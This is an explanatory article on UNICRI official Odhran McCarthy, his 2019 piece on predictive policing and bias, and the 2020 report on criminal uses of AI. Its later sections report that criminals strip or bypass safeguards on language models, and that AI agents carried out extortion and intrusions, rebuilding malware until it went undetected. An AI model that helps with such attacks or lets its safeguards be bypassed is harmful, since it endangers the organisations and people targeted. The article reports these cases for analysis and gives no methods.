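# Odhran McCarthy: career at UNICRI and work on AI in law enforcement

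## Education, posts at UNICRI and the Centre in The Hague

Odhran James McCarthy works for the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), a UN research and training body headquartered in Turin. He came from international law to work on crime and new technology, specifically how police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) and how criminals and terrorists could exploit it.

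In 2019 Odhran McCarthy wrote a short article on predictive policing, the use of past crime data to forecast where and when crime is likely, or who may be involved. In 2020 he co-wrote a report on criminal uses of AI with six others. He is also credited in other UNICRI publications, two of which the institute produced with INTERPOL, the International Criminal Police Organization. Public information about his career is limited to a two-sentence author's note, a paragraph on a conference website and the acknowledgements in a few reports.

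### UNICRI and its Centre for AI and Robotics

UNICRI's *Briefing by the Acting Director* (2025), a speech to the UN's Economic and Social Council, traces the institute's mandate to a resolution that the Council adopted on 30 July 1965. Sources differ on the founding year. End Violence's short profile, *The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute*, says the Secretary-General established it in 1967, while a 2026 UNICRI notice gives 1968. UNICRI still helps governments, intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental organisations draw up and carry out better policies on crime prevention and justice. The Dutch government's page for the institute, NL Host Nation's *United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute*, adds that it works to ease cross-border cooperation between police forces and between courts.

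UNICRI produces reports, runs courses and gives advice. By its own count, it published more than 30 reports and ran 112 training and support activities for almost 6,000 practitioners in the two years to June 2025. Subjects included the trafficking of critical minerals and child exploitation material made with AI. The institute also runs master's programmes in law. All of this work depends on voluntary contributions. Without an assured budget, UNICRI has good reason to keep someone close to the member states, which is relevant to McCarthy's later post.

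UNICRI began its AI work in early 2015 with a programme on AI and robotics. According to *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, an older page on its website, the institute then signed a host country agreement (which lets an international body set up in a state's territory) for a specialised centre in The Hague. The city and the Dutch foreign ministry supported it. When UNICRI describes this Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics ("the Centre"), it gives September 2017 as the opening date, although a UNICRI news item about celebrating the launch is dated 10 July 2019.

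Irakli Beridze headed the Centre in 2020 and still did in 2026. I4ADA, an institute concerned with accountability in the digital age, lists him as a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Artificial Intelligence Council and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and as an adviser to governments. His name repeatedly appears above McCarthy's in credits, usually as the person who gave "guidance".

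The Centre's remit has changed over the years. On its older page, UNICRI complained that there was no dedicated international discussion of what AI and robotics would mean for law enforcement and national security, and it named policymakers and other officials as its main audience. Its concerns then included robots physically harming people and automation causing so much unemployment that migration and crime would rise. The benefits it hoped for included a robot that could respond to a bomb threat in place of an officer.

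By the time of UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026), the audience had become police, courts and prison services, and the priorities had become more practical. The Centre now studies how criminals and terrorists might use AI and how to counter them. It warns about deepfakes, which are voice or video generated or altered with AI. It supports policy on facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to confirm or find an identity. It explores pilot tools for investigating the sexual abuse of children online, and it trains police under a project called AI for Safer Children. With INTERPOL, it issued the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement (the AI Toolkit) in 2023 and a revision in 2024. McCarthy's documented subjects, the use of AI by police and by criminals, are both fairly central to these priorities.

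### Studies and posts

McCarthy studied at University College Cork in Ireland, the Philipps-Universität Marburg in Germany and the Rijksuniversiteit Groningen in the Netherlands, according to *Speaker Details*, a conference page by the Arab Academy for Science, Technology and Maritime Transport (AASTMT). The page lists the universities in that order, but he may not have attended them in that order.

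His field was international law and the law of international organizations, which governs what organizations such as the UN may do, how they deal with their members and what immunities they have. This background appears on the AASTMT page and in the author's note that United Nations University printed under his article in February 2019. The two use nearly the same phrase and seem to come from a single biography, so the later source adds little independent support to the earlier one.

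The earliest dated record of McCarthy at UNICRI is from July 2018, when the institute and INTERPOL held a meeting in Singapore on AI for police. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement*, the report that followed, lists him among UNICRI's representatives and acknowledges his "substantive support" for the meeting and the report. The same list credits Beridze with designing and running the initiative.

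Seven months later, in the author's note of February 2019, McCarthy has the title "Senior Fellow – Project Officer" and supports the development and implementation of the Centre's activities. His publication credits from 2020 fit the role of someone who helps to build and run projects under a head of centre. He contributed to at least three publications that year, two of them with his colleague Maria Eira. Another colleague, Sophie van de Meulengraaf, supported him on one report and led a different one with his support, so roles evidently changed from project to project.

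He later became UNICRI's New York Liaison Officer. According to AASTMT, he works from UN Headquarters, where he handles the institute's engagement with the wider UN system and its dealings with member states. UNICRI also keeps liaison offices in Rome and Geneva. The New York office places the institute near diplomats whose governments may fund its projects and whose Council hears its briefings. UNICRI (2026) announced a ten-week course with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime for police advisers and diplomatic staff, starting on 24 March 2026 at UN Headquarters. The course is an example of the institute's work in New York, but it is not evidence of what McCarthy himself does there.

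According to the same paragraph, he still works on UNICRI's cyber and new technology portfolio alongside his diplomatic post, particularly on police use of AI tools such as facial recognition, the malicious use of emerging technologies by organised crime, terrorists and violent extremists, and the dark web. The dark web is the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software and that hides their identities.

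### How far to trust the Cairo speaker page

Much of this rests on one AASTMT page with obvious mistakes. The page calls him "Dr. Audreyhan James McCarthy". Its heading gives his post as "Director of the Artificial Intelligence Program" and has "Regional" for "Interregional" in the institute's name. The paragraph underneath has the institute's name right but lists the liaison post instead of the directorship.

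The page is for a conference held at the Arab League's headquarters in Cairo on 2 and 3 February 2025. The programme, AASTMT's *Arab Dialogue Circle on "Artificial Intelligence in the Arab World"* (2025), repeats the wrong first name and the director's title, so the two documents probably drew on the same speaker list. The misspelling seems to have come from transliterating the name into Arabic and then back by ear. The programme is inconsistent with other guests' names too, listing a Stanford professor as Waguih Ishak in one session and Wagih Ishaq in another.

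The director's title is almost certainly wrong, because it conflicts with the text below it and UNICRI names Beridze as the head of its AI centre both before and after the conference. The doctorate is harder to judge. UNICRI and INTERPOL call McCarthy "Mr." in three sets of acknowledgements, but everyone in those lists is Mr. or Ms., which may be house style, and he could have earned a doctorate since. No other source supports the doctorate, so it is safer to leave out "Dr."

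The paragraph is more trustworthy than its heading because it uses UNICRI's own vocabulary, agrees with the 2019 author's note where the two overlap, and contains details that a conference organiser would be unlikely to invent. McCarthy or his office probably supplied it. However, it could have been some months old when AASTMT posted it, and no public source has confirmed since February 2025 that he held the position. The evidence therefore supports saying only that he was a liaison officer as of early 2025.

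The Cairo programme lists McCarthy first among seven panellists in a session on the ethics of AI, with topics including transparency, accountability and biased data. The *Final Statement of the Arab Dialogue Circle on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the organisers, AASTMT and Naif Arab University for Security Sciences (NAUSS), calls for an Arab charter on AI ethics and a common legislative framework. The participants made these recommendations as a body, so none can be attributed to McCarthy individually.

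The public record does not include McCarthy's degrees or their dates, the year he joined UNICRI, how he came to work there, or when he moved to New York.

### Signed, co-written, supported and institutional work

Much UN writing is collective, so how much a reader can learn about McCarthy from each text depends on how it is credited. The 2019 article is the only text whose argument can be attributed to him without qualification. He is its only named author, and United Nations University printed a notice under it saying that the opinions are the author's.

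McCarthy worked on two reports that came out in 2020. One, on criminal uses of AI, was a joint project of the security company Trend Micro, the European police agency Europol and UNICRI, and he is the sixth of its seven named authors. The other, *Towards Responsible AI Innovation*, came out on 19 May 2020 and was the second joint report by INTERPOL and UNICRI on AI for police. According to the acknowledgements, McCarthy and Eira prepared it, with support from three colleagues and guidance from Beridze and INTERPOL's Steffen Ousdal. Preparing a report means doing most of the drafting, or close to it, so this one is good evidence of his work and knowledge. It is weaker evidence of his opinions, because both organisations had to be satisfied with every page.

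A credit for support is even weaker evidence of McCarthy's own views. He has one for the report on the Singapore meeting and another for UNICRI's *Special Collection on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which van de Meulengraaf collated with help from him and Ana Rodriguez Tamayo, under Beridze's guidance. The collection holds eight articles by outside writers, on subjects as varied as facial recognition in policing, deepfakes as a problem for criminal justice, and social network analysis as evidence in Italian courts. In the opening article, Francisco Tomás Rizzi and Agustín Pera, two lawyers from Buenos Aires, argue that judges should weigh each use of AI against the rights it affects, case by case. McCarthy may or may not agree with them. UNICRI states that the opinions are the writers' own, and Beridze adds in the foreword that the institute does not endorse any use of AI described in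 the volume.

The remaining publications are institutional reports, which UNICRI issues in its own name with no individual authors. Two from 2021 are in McCarthy's field. UNICRI's Centre wrote both with the United Nations Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), part of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism. *Algorithms and Terrorism* is about how terrorists might use AI, and Saudi Arabia paid for the research behind it. *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* is a guide for agencies in South and South-East Asia, funded by Japan. The acknowledgements in both reports thank the donor but name no writer.

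Unless UNICRI says who drafted the two terrorism reports, they should be attributed to the institutions that issued them. McCarthy may have worked on the first, since he had the expertise and AASTMT later described terrorist use of new technology as part of his portfolio. A footnote in it lists him among the seven names on the 2020 report on criminal uses of AI, and UNICRI and UNCCT describe that report's findings as their "point of departure". But the footnote credits him only with the 2020 report.

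## The 2019 article on predictive policing

McCarthy's article on predictive policing draws on the Singapore meeting he had supported seven months earlier and overlaps with the report on that meeting.

### The Singapore meeting

INTERPOL's Innovation Centre and UNICRI's Centre held the meeting on 11 and 12 July 2018 to learn what police forces were doing with AI and robots, and what criminals might do with them. According to INTERPOL and UNICRI, 47 people from 20 countries attended: 25 from law enforcement, 14 from industry, five academics and three from civil society. No police force from Africa or the Americas was on the list.

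The police delegates described projects in their own countries and sorted them into four stages of maturity. Software to spot stolen cars was still a concept. Tools to forecast protests and crimes were prototypes, as were robots that patrol a perimeter. Forces were evaluating border drones, voice analysis for phone calls, and predictive policing systems that help commanders allocate officers. Only two tools had been approved for use: a bot that finds legally privileged information and a "crime anticipation system" that forecasts when and where crime will happen. The second was probably Dutch, since the Dutch police attended and *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review, mentions a system of that name in Amsterdam.

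Crime forecasting was therefore among the most mature uses of AI that the delegates described, and prediction and analysis was the category they cited most. But the stages show only how far each force had got with a tool, not whether the tool worked.

The meeting's main findings were that police lacked expertise in AI, that some countries were far ahead of others, and that forces needed more international coordination. INTERPOL and UNICRI also expected AI to increase police surveillance considerably. They asked that the use of AI be fair, accountable, transparent and explainable, and they advised police chiefs that an automated analysis should stand up to scrutiny in court. Some of the participants' ideas are hard to reconcile with that advice, such as predicting which individuals were at risk of radicalisation and reading a suspect's emotions for signs of involvement in a crime.

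The report credits both McCarthy and Kevin Anthony of INTERPOL with "substantive support", and three outside experts reviewed and contributed to it. It has much in common with McCarthy's article. Both call law enforcement an information-based activity in nearly the same words, and both argue that if police take the lead on ethical AI, others "may follow" (the report) or "will follow" (the article). The report came out in 2019, before July, so either could be a source for the other. The ideas in McCarthy's article may therefore not have originated with him.

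### The argument of the article

In *Turning the Tide on Crime with Predictive Policing*, McCarthy (2019) starts from the premise that policing depends on information, since officers gather intelligence and evidence and then act on it. AI can process far more of this material than people can, so he calls it "a perfect partner for law enforcement". United Nations University published the article on 26 February 2019 and reprinted it two days later, again with a notice that the opinions are his.

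McCarthy writes that predictive policing tools take the type, place, date and time of past crimes from police records and estimate where and when particular crimes are likely, so that a commander can send patrols there. He contrasts them with the film *Minority Report*, in which people with visions of the future identify offenders before they act. He reports that about 40 American agencies had used a tool from the company PredPol since 2012, and that another company, Palantir, had tested tools in Chicago, Los Angeles, New Orleans and New York. No country yet had a national programme, though Japan planned one before the 2020 Olympics.

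McCarthy does not keep to this definition. A few paragraphs later, he suggests that police could combine forecasting with facial recognition, and might even use expressions that indicate guilt to predict who will commit a crime. He had earlier set aside such predictions about individuals as fiction. Here he presents them as a possible benefit, and does not ask whether a face can show guilt.

McCarthy says that "the jury is still out" on whether predictive policing reduces crime. His main worry is bias. If past policing was biased, the records will be too, and so will any forecast a tool makes from them. These forecasts may change how police see a community and how they decide when to make arrests or use force. Police may over-police some areas and neglect others whose residents need help but do not feel comfortable calling them.

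Secrecy makes this worse because the public often cannot find out how a tool makes its forecast or what officers do with it. McCarthy thinks this could undermine faith in the police as an institution. He notes that people had already brought cases over Palantir's tools in the four American cities. He proposes fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, and giving affected people a say in how police develop and use the tools. He concludes that if the data is biased, "the risks will trump any benefits".

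### How a biased record sustains itself

McCarthy's account of bias covers only the first forecast. The bias can carry into later ones, because police use the forecast to decide where to send officers, and those officers create many of the records used for the next forecast.

In an invented city, two districts, North and South, each have 200 crimes a month. Because police have patrolled North more heavily in the past, their records show 60 crimes there and 40 in South. The force has ten patrols, and each records ten crimes a month wherever it goes. If the force assigns patrols in proportion to the records, six go to North and four to South, and they again record 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. The forecast therefore looks accurate every month, even though it wrongly predicts more crime in North than in South.

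Now suppose the force sends all ten patrols to the district with the most recorded crime. The patrols record 100 new crimes in North and none in South. With nobody in South to discover the mistake, the running total goes from 60–40 to 160–40, and North's share of recorded crime rises from 60% to 80%, then to 87% a month later.

This depends on patrols being the only source of records, which is often untrue. Suppose residents of each district phone in 50 crimes a month and patrols find another 100 in total, divided according to the previous month's records. North's share then falls to 55%, then 52.5%, and approaches the correct 50%. Victims' reports correct the error, so the loop should be a bigger problem for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, than for burglary.

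McCarthy points out that some people do not feel comfortable calling the police. If, for this reason, residents of South report only 30 crimes a month, North's share rises slowly from 60% and settles at 62.5%, although the two districts still have equal crime.

### The COMPAS dispute

McCarthy's one example of biased data is COMPAS, a score that American judges used to help assess whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica investigated it in 2016 and, according to McCarthy, concluded that "the data appeared to be biased against minorities". His summary is loose, because ProPublica's central finding concerned the score's mistakes. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of the white defendants. These percentages are the score's false-positive rates for the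 two groups.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 defendants, 60% of those labelled "high" reoffend and 20% of those labelled "low" do, so the labels mean the same thing in both groups. In the first group, 50 people are labelled "high", including 20 of the 60 who do not reoffend (33%). In the second, only 25 people are labelled "high", including 10 of the 70 who do not reoffend (14%).

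The difference arises because the groups reoffend at different rates, 40% and 30%. When these rates differ, no imperfect score can be equally calibrated for both groups and also give them equal rates of both kinds of error (flagging people who don't reoffend and missing people who do). Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, even if the software improves.

However, the calibration defence has a weakness that supports McCarthy's worry. Courts and researchers rarely observe reoffending itself. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) points out that re-arrest, which developers use instead, is an inaccurate and biased measure. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap between 40% and 30% comes from policing, and a score that is well calibrated to arrests can still give the wrong risk of reoffending.

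COMPAS is still an awkward example for an article about where to send patrols, because it rates individuals, and a judge may use the rating when deciding about someone's liberty. A bad forecast about a street usually affects any one person less severely and less certainly, which is one reason the 2024 review covers only forecasts about places.

### Accuracy and effects on crime

The review found 161 studies of forecasting tools that combine several sources of data, such as crime records and census figures. Only six tested a tool in the field. The other 155 used historical data, and 134 of those tested an algorithm on past crimes. Results were favourable in 130 of the 134. The reviewers suspect publication bias, since researchers are more likely to submit successful results. As in the invented city, a forecast can also match the recorded crimes very well when the records are wrong.

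The Philadelphia study is one of the better designed of the six field studies. Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) divided 20 police districts into four equal groups. In the first group, officers only knew about the forecasts. In the second, marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, and in the third, unmarked cars did. The fourth was a control. Property crime fell by 31% where marked cars patrolled, and it did not move to nearby areas. Unmarked cars had no detectable effect. None of the three approaches reduced violent crime. It rose by 24% under marked patrols, but there were too few incidents to conclude much from that increase.

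In Shreveport, Louisiana, Hunt and colleagues (2014) compared three treated areas with three control areas. Property crime fell by 35% in the first four months in a treated area with a dedicated officer, but the overall effect was not statistically significant. The researchers partly attributed this to police not keeping up the programme. In Indianapolis, Carter and colleagues (2021) found that patrols reduced violence in places chosen for overall social harm, including drug overdoses, but had no significant effect in ordinary crime hot spots. They also found that the patrols did not lead to disproportionate arrests of minorities. This is some evidence, from one city, that forecasting does not always make policing more discriminatory.

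The strongest-looking result in the review is only loosely related to the AI that McCarthy describes. Braga and Bond (2008) identified 34 hot spots in Lowell, Massachusetts, and randomly chose half for policing tailored to local problems. Calls about crime fell by 19.8%. The researchers had ranked the places using emergency calls and officers' knowledge. The two remaining studies, on road accidents in Nashville and injuries from violence in Cardiff, are even less related to his subject.

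The review also leaves out tools that use only police crime records, the kind discussed in McCarthy's article. Mohler and colleagues (2015), two of whom co-founded PredPol, ran the best-known trial of such a tool. In Los Angeles, they randomly alternated between patrol maps from an algorithm and from a crime analyst. Patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while the analyst's maps had no significant effect. The comparison with an analyst is particularly useful because researchers already agree that extra patrols in hot spots reduce crime, so comparing forecast-led patrols with ordinary policing would not show how much of the benefit comes from the forecast.

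McCarthy's judgement that the "jury is still out" was reasonable in 2019 and still is. Forecasts seem to help somewhat with property crime when police follow them with visible patrols. The evidence on violent crime is weak.

### Bans and continued use since 2019

Two of PredPol's early customers soon gave it up. Los Angeles police stopped using it in April 2020, and their chief cited the financial strain of the pandemic as the reason. The city council of Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing that June.

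By contrast, at least 33 British police forces have used predictive tools, according to Amnesty International UK's *Police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with crime predicting tech*, which announced a report from February 2025. Of these, 32 forecast crime by place and 11 assessed individuals. In January 2026, the Home Office announced £140 million for its PoliceAI programme, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

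Amnesty International UK wants a ban on predictive policing, partly because it says these tools send officers back to communities they already stop too often. In Lambeth, a London borough where police had begun to use a forecasting method, officers stopped black people more than four times as often as white people between December 2020 and October 2021, and 80% of those stops led to no further action. These figures are troubling, but isolating the tool's effect would require comparing them with figures from the years before it was introduced, or from similar boroughs that did not use it.

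The European Union chose a much narrower ban. Its AI Act prohibits AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, or on personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data. For example, a police force could not predict criminal behaviour solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

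The word "solely" limits the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts about a crime. Such a system counts as high-risk and must meet other requirements, including human oversight. A police force that adds other factors to a profile would avoid the ban only if those factors were real and meaningful. Forecasts about places fall outside the ban if they involve no individual profiling, so the Act still allows the tools that McCarthy defined in 2019, but it is stricter about his idea of predicting offenders from their faces.

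The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, and became enforceable that August. By early 2026 no authority had announced any action under it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. National governments can also act without relying on the ban. The Dutch justice ministry told its probation service to fix or abandon OxRec, a reoffending score the service used about 44,000 times a year, after an investigation found that its risk estimates were wrong in a quarter of cases.

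In June 2026, Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* called for a ban on risk profiling in crime control, migration and social security, even when a human makes the final decision, which is far more than the EU had done. The underlying report also rejects predictions of crime at a specific location, as Computer Weekly reported, and calls such systems "scientific malpractice". That goes too far for location-based predictions, because the Los Angeles and Philadelphia trials, though limited, suggest that forecasts of property crime can be of some use.

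McCarthy and Amnesty International disagree mainly about whether anyone can remove the bias. McCarthy wrote that the risks outweigh the benefits *if* the data is biased, which leaves room for better data and careful use. Amnesty holds that data about people is never objective and that no technical measure can fix this. If both claims are true, police should not use these tools. McCarthy did not accept Amnesty's claim, at least in 2019, since he went on to recommend ways of using the tools well.

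British campaigners are divided too. Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* supports a ban on crime prediction, while Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for independent testing before and during use, and a ban only on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. Liberty's position is much closer to McCarthy's, but Liberty wants an independent regulator to enforce the rules, whereas he hoped the police would set the example themselves.

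## The 2020 report on criminal uses of AI

After his 2019 article on police use of AI, McCarthy was credited on a November 2020 report about criminal use of AI, a subject that later became part of his portfolio at UNICRI.

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol announced their report, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, in a joint press release on 19 November 2020 (UNICRI, 2020). Three of its seven writers worked for Trend Micro, two for Europol's European Cybercrime Centre, and two, McCarthy and Maria Eira, for UNICRI. The report does not credit individual sections, so no passage can be identified as McCarthy's. The order of the names does not show his share of the work either, because the report groups its writers by employer and lists him fourth, while a footnote in a later UN report lists him sixth. UNICRI added a disclaimer that the findings do not necessarily reflect its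 views.

### The search for AI in malware

The project began with the question of whether anyone had seen criminals abusing AI. The three organisations pooled what they knew and held a workshop in March 2020. The participants included cybercrime investigators from a taskforce at Europol, members of the International Criminal Court and some of the cybercrime centre's outside advisers. The writers also read published research, looked through criminal forums and searched for malware (malicious software) that used machine learning.

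They searched in two ways. First, they wrote rules to recognise traces of code from each of three popular toolkits for building machine-learning systems. They ran these rules on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and kept only files that at least two of those programs had flagged. The first few matches were false alarms, and the refined rules produced no matches.

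But malware does not need to contain its own AI, because it can send data to an AI service in the cloud. So the writers listed the services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other providers, and checked Trend Micro's records for malware that had connected to any of them, but again found none. They suggested that cloud AI might cost criminals too much at scale, or might expose them.

The report acknowledges that it cannot prove such malware does not exist. Elsewhere it is less careful, calling techniques that security researchers had studied "proof that criminals are already taking steps" to use AI more widely. An academic experiment is not evidence of what criminals are doing.

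Both searches would also miss a password-stealing program that a criminal had asked a chatbot to write, because the finished program contains no machine learning and never contacts an AI service. This omission was reasonable in 2020, when OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 was only a few months old, but it is a major limitation for anyone reading the report now.

The forums yielded more, although according to the report discussions of AI were not yet numerous. One seller rented out software for solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, for 4,000 roubles a week (about $54). Others offered bots that imitated human listeners to inflate a song's plays on Spotify, or a tool that could supposedly clone a voice from five seconds of speech. These advertisements are evidence of demand, but not that the products worked. In the press release, a Trend Micro research head said that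 AI was "already being used" for password guessing, CAPTCHA-breaking and voice cloning. The report describes real victims of voice cloning, but its evidence for password guessing is limited to forum posts and laboratory results, such as a system that matched 51% to 73% more passwords than a standard tool did alone.

### Uses and abuses, present and future

The report distinguishes malicious *uses* of AI, in which criminals use it as a tool in their own attacks, from malicious *abuses*, in which they attack or trick AI systems that belong to others. Cloning a voice to commit fraud is a use, while putting tape on a road sign to fool a self-driving car is an abuse. In one field test, a small piece of tape led an image recognition system to read a 35 mph limit as 85 mph 58% of the time.

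The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A carmaker can make its image recognition harder to fool, but it can do nothing about cloned voices, which are a problem for banks, employers and police. The report does not apply the distinction consistently. It refers to the "malicious abuse of deepfakes", although deepfakes are tools by its own definition. It also presents DeepLocker, a prototype by IBM researchers, as an example of subverting existing AI systems, but DeepLocker is malware that itself uses a neural network, to conceal which target will trigger it.

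The second division, between present and future, is also imprecise. "Present" covers documented cases and research, so it includes demonstrations at hacker conferences that no criminal is known to have copied. "Future" is for things with no evidence or literature yet, but that chapter includes the road-sign test and a stunt from February 2020, in which an artist pulled a cart of 99 phones through the streets and made Google Maps show a traffic jam. Criminals were not doing very much with AI in 2020, but a reader has to check each example to see this, because the chapter headings don't separate actual criminal use from demonstrations.

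### The deepfake case study

The report ends with a long case study of deepfakes. Many deepfakes are made with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces images, the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves as the other does.

Criminals were rarely using deepfakes for profit, according to the report. In September 2019 the company Deeptrace found 15,000 deepfake videos online. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and nearly all of the pornographic ones put the faces of female celebrities on other people's bodies. In March 2019 an executive at a British energy firm sent nearly £200,000 to a Hungarian bank account after a call in which a criminal imitated a chief executive's voice. The security company Symantec knew of three such attacks, including this one.

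The report gives three reasons for the low take-up: people soon expose a fake, a convincing one takes skill, and older tricks are cheaper. The first reason applies much more to a public video than to a phone call, where the fake only has to fool the victim until they send the money. The report predicted that less skill would be needed as tools improved.

The report also describes harm from a video that was probably genuine. In late 2018, Gabon's president appeared in a recording after months out of public view. Many people took it for a deepfake that hid his true condition, and soldiers attempted a coup. According to the report, such doubt may be more damaging than any single fake, since it also lets people dismiss real evidence against them.

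Forgers were already adapting to detection methods. In 2018 researchers noticed that faces in deepfake videos did not blink normally, and soon after they published this, faces in new deepfakes did. The report concludes that no single technique can catch every kind of forgery. For a suspicious phone call, it recommends hanging up and ringing back, which works however good the imitation is.

### Recommendations

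The general recommendations cover the use of AI against crime, further research, secure design, policy and outreach. Several are sensible but vague. The report recommends that governments and companies "promote", "enhance" and "foster" various things, mostly without specifying who should act first or what it would cost. The more specific recommendations include ranking threats by risk, setting technical standards for the security of AI systems, and subjecting police use of AI to ethical guidelines and effective oversight. The report also recommends deepfake laws that do not depend on a particular technology, so that legislators do not have to keep rewriting them.

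The report recommends that people "de-escalate politically loaded rhetoric" about AI in cybersecurity, because such rhetoric can obstruct the industry and the police. It does not define the term, and it also calls for informed public debate about the effects on individual rights. Critics of police AI could reasonably worry about whether their objections would count as debate or as loaded rhetoric. Europol and Trend Micro both had an interest in how those objections were classified.

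### The forecasts and the evidence from 2025 and 2026

The writers predicted that criminals would increasingly sell AI to other criminals as a service. They reasoned that building an AI tool takes expertise and data, and that a criminal who has paid for these can recover the money by serving many customers. This has partly come true. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes the dark web as an important hub for malicious language models, which criminals build themselves or adapt from commercial ones by removing the safeguards. Groups that rent out ransomware are adding AI functions to attract customers.

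However, Europol also cites industry intelligence that fraudsters often use public models whose safeguards they have bypassed. Legitimate companies made the large investment that the 2020 writers had in mind, and criminals can benefit from it without a specialist supplier. Some do so without paying. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one attacker used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

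The 2020 report's forecasts about fraud have been the most accurate. It described a scammer who lets software handle the first three emails with each target, then spends time only on people who seem easy to deceive. By 2025, according to Europol, fraud centres were increasingly using voice chatbots to screen victims in bulk before passing them to human operators. Criminals also used AI to impersonate bank helpdesks and police officers, and to make fake messages from company executives more realistic. These examples concern generative AI as a whole, so they don't show how much fraud depends on cloned voices or faces. The report's warning that deepfakes would add to child sexual abuse material was also correct. Europol reports that AI-generated material is increasing and making it harder to identify victims.

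Automated intrusion has gone further than the report anticipated. In 2020 it consisted of researchers' tools that could test a website or server for weaknesses. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models were carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks, not just advising on them. One criminal operation used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

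By 2026 some attackers were delegating most of their work to AI agents. Anthropic describes an extortion group that broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The group then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly everything. In a separate espionage operation that Anthropic links to Russia, agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The 2020 report had described a laboratory version of this, in which an AI system altered a malicious file until antivirus software missed it.

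Europol is more cautious and calls AI that plans and acts by itself a "developing" driver of crime. The two accounts are compatible. Riehle (2026) notes in *IOCTA 2026* that Europol's assessment covers 2025, and the remark comes from its chapter on fraud. Anthropic's cases run to August 2026, and the company says it chose the most notable ones and that they are not typical. It can also see only the misuse of its own models. Together, the two accounts suggest that AI-run intrusion is real and spreading, but they do not show what share of attacks it accounts for.

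The report's weakest forecasts involve physical objects. It describes a scenario in which criminals trap self-driving cars inside rings of misleading road signs, and calls it "safe to assume" that tiny explosive drones with facial recognition would soon be in criminal hands. Six years later, fraud, ransomware, data theft and the sexual exploitation of children online dominate Europol's cybercrime assessment. This is only weak evidence against the drone forecast, since a cybercrime assessment is unlikely to focus on drones, but the report gave little reason for such confidence.

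The 2020 report mostly missed how criminals could use general-purpose AI models as assistants. It noted that GPT-3 could turn a description into working code, which would help people with bad intentions and few skills, and suggested that it might become "the next deepfake". But it treated GPT-3 as a writing tool, and it looked for AI inside malware when the bigger change was AI helping to make malware. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI for offensive tooling such as writing malware. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic had caught, so the figure can't be applied to criminals in general, but it does show how much a search for AI inside malware would overlook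 today.

The recommendations have a corresponding gap, because they give AI companies no role in screening their own customers, which is now one of the main defences. Anthropic used the same study to improve its software for detecting its highest-risk users, after finding that how well they coordinate AI to do the work now distinguishes them, rather than technical skill, as before.

### *Algorithms and Terrorism*

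*Algorithms and Terrorism*, a report by UNICRI and UNCCT, built on the 2020 report by examining whether terrorists would use AI too. Its copyright is from 2021 and its experts met on 9 February that year, although some press coverage dated it to May 2025. It therefore predates the chatbots and criminal cases described above.

UNICRI and UNCCT found no clear evidence that any terrorist organisation had directly used AI to improve or amplify an attack. They found only weak signs of interest in the technology. In 2016 the Islamic State group (ISIL) released a video of a car bomb with mannequins inside, but the car was remote-controlled. In March 2020 an ISIL supporter circulated a video about facial recognition, which mainly warned that the authorities could identify people who covered their faces. ISIL's drones were a better precedent for how terrorists might adopt AI, because the group began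 using them successfully less than a year after first showing interest, although people, not AI, controlled them.

The report then assesses the threat as a combination of intention and capability. For intention, it borrows two lists from the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin. Terrorists tend to want weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple, transportable, concealable and effective, and AI does not reliably fit that description. They also like technologies that work in many contexts, magnify the effects of other technologies, have symbolic weight and can be used in unexpected ways, and AI fits these criteria better. The report says only that it is "perhaps prudent" to consider that terrorists may have some intention of exploring AI.

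The report concludes that groups such as ISIL could not develop AI themselves, since their hackers mostly ran other people's programs without really understanding them. But they might be able to buy it. In November 2020, an activist reportedly paid about $200 for access to Moscow's facial recognition system and received a detailed record of her own movements.

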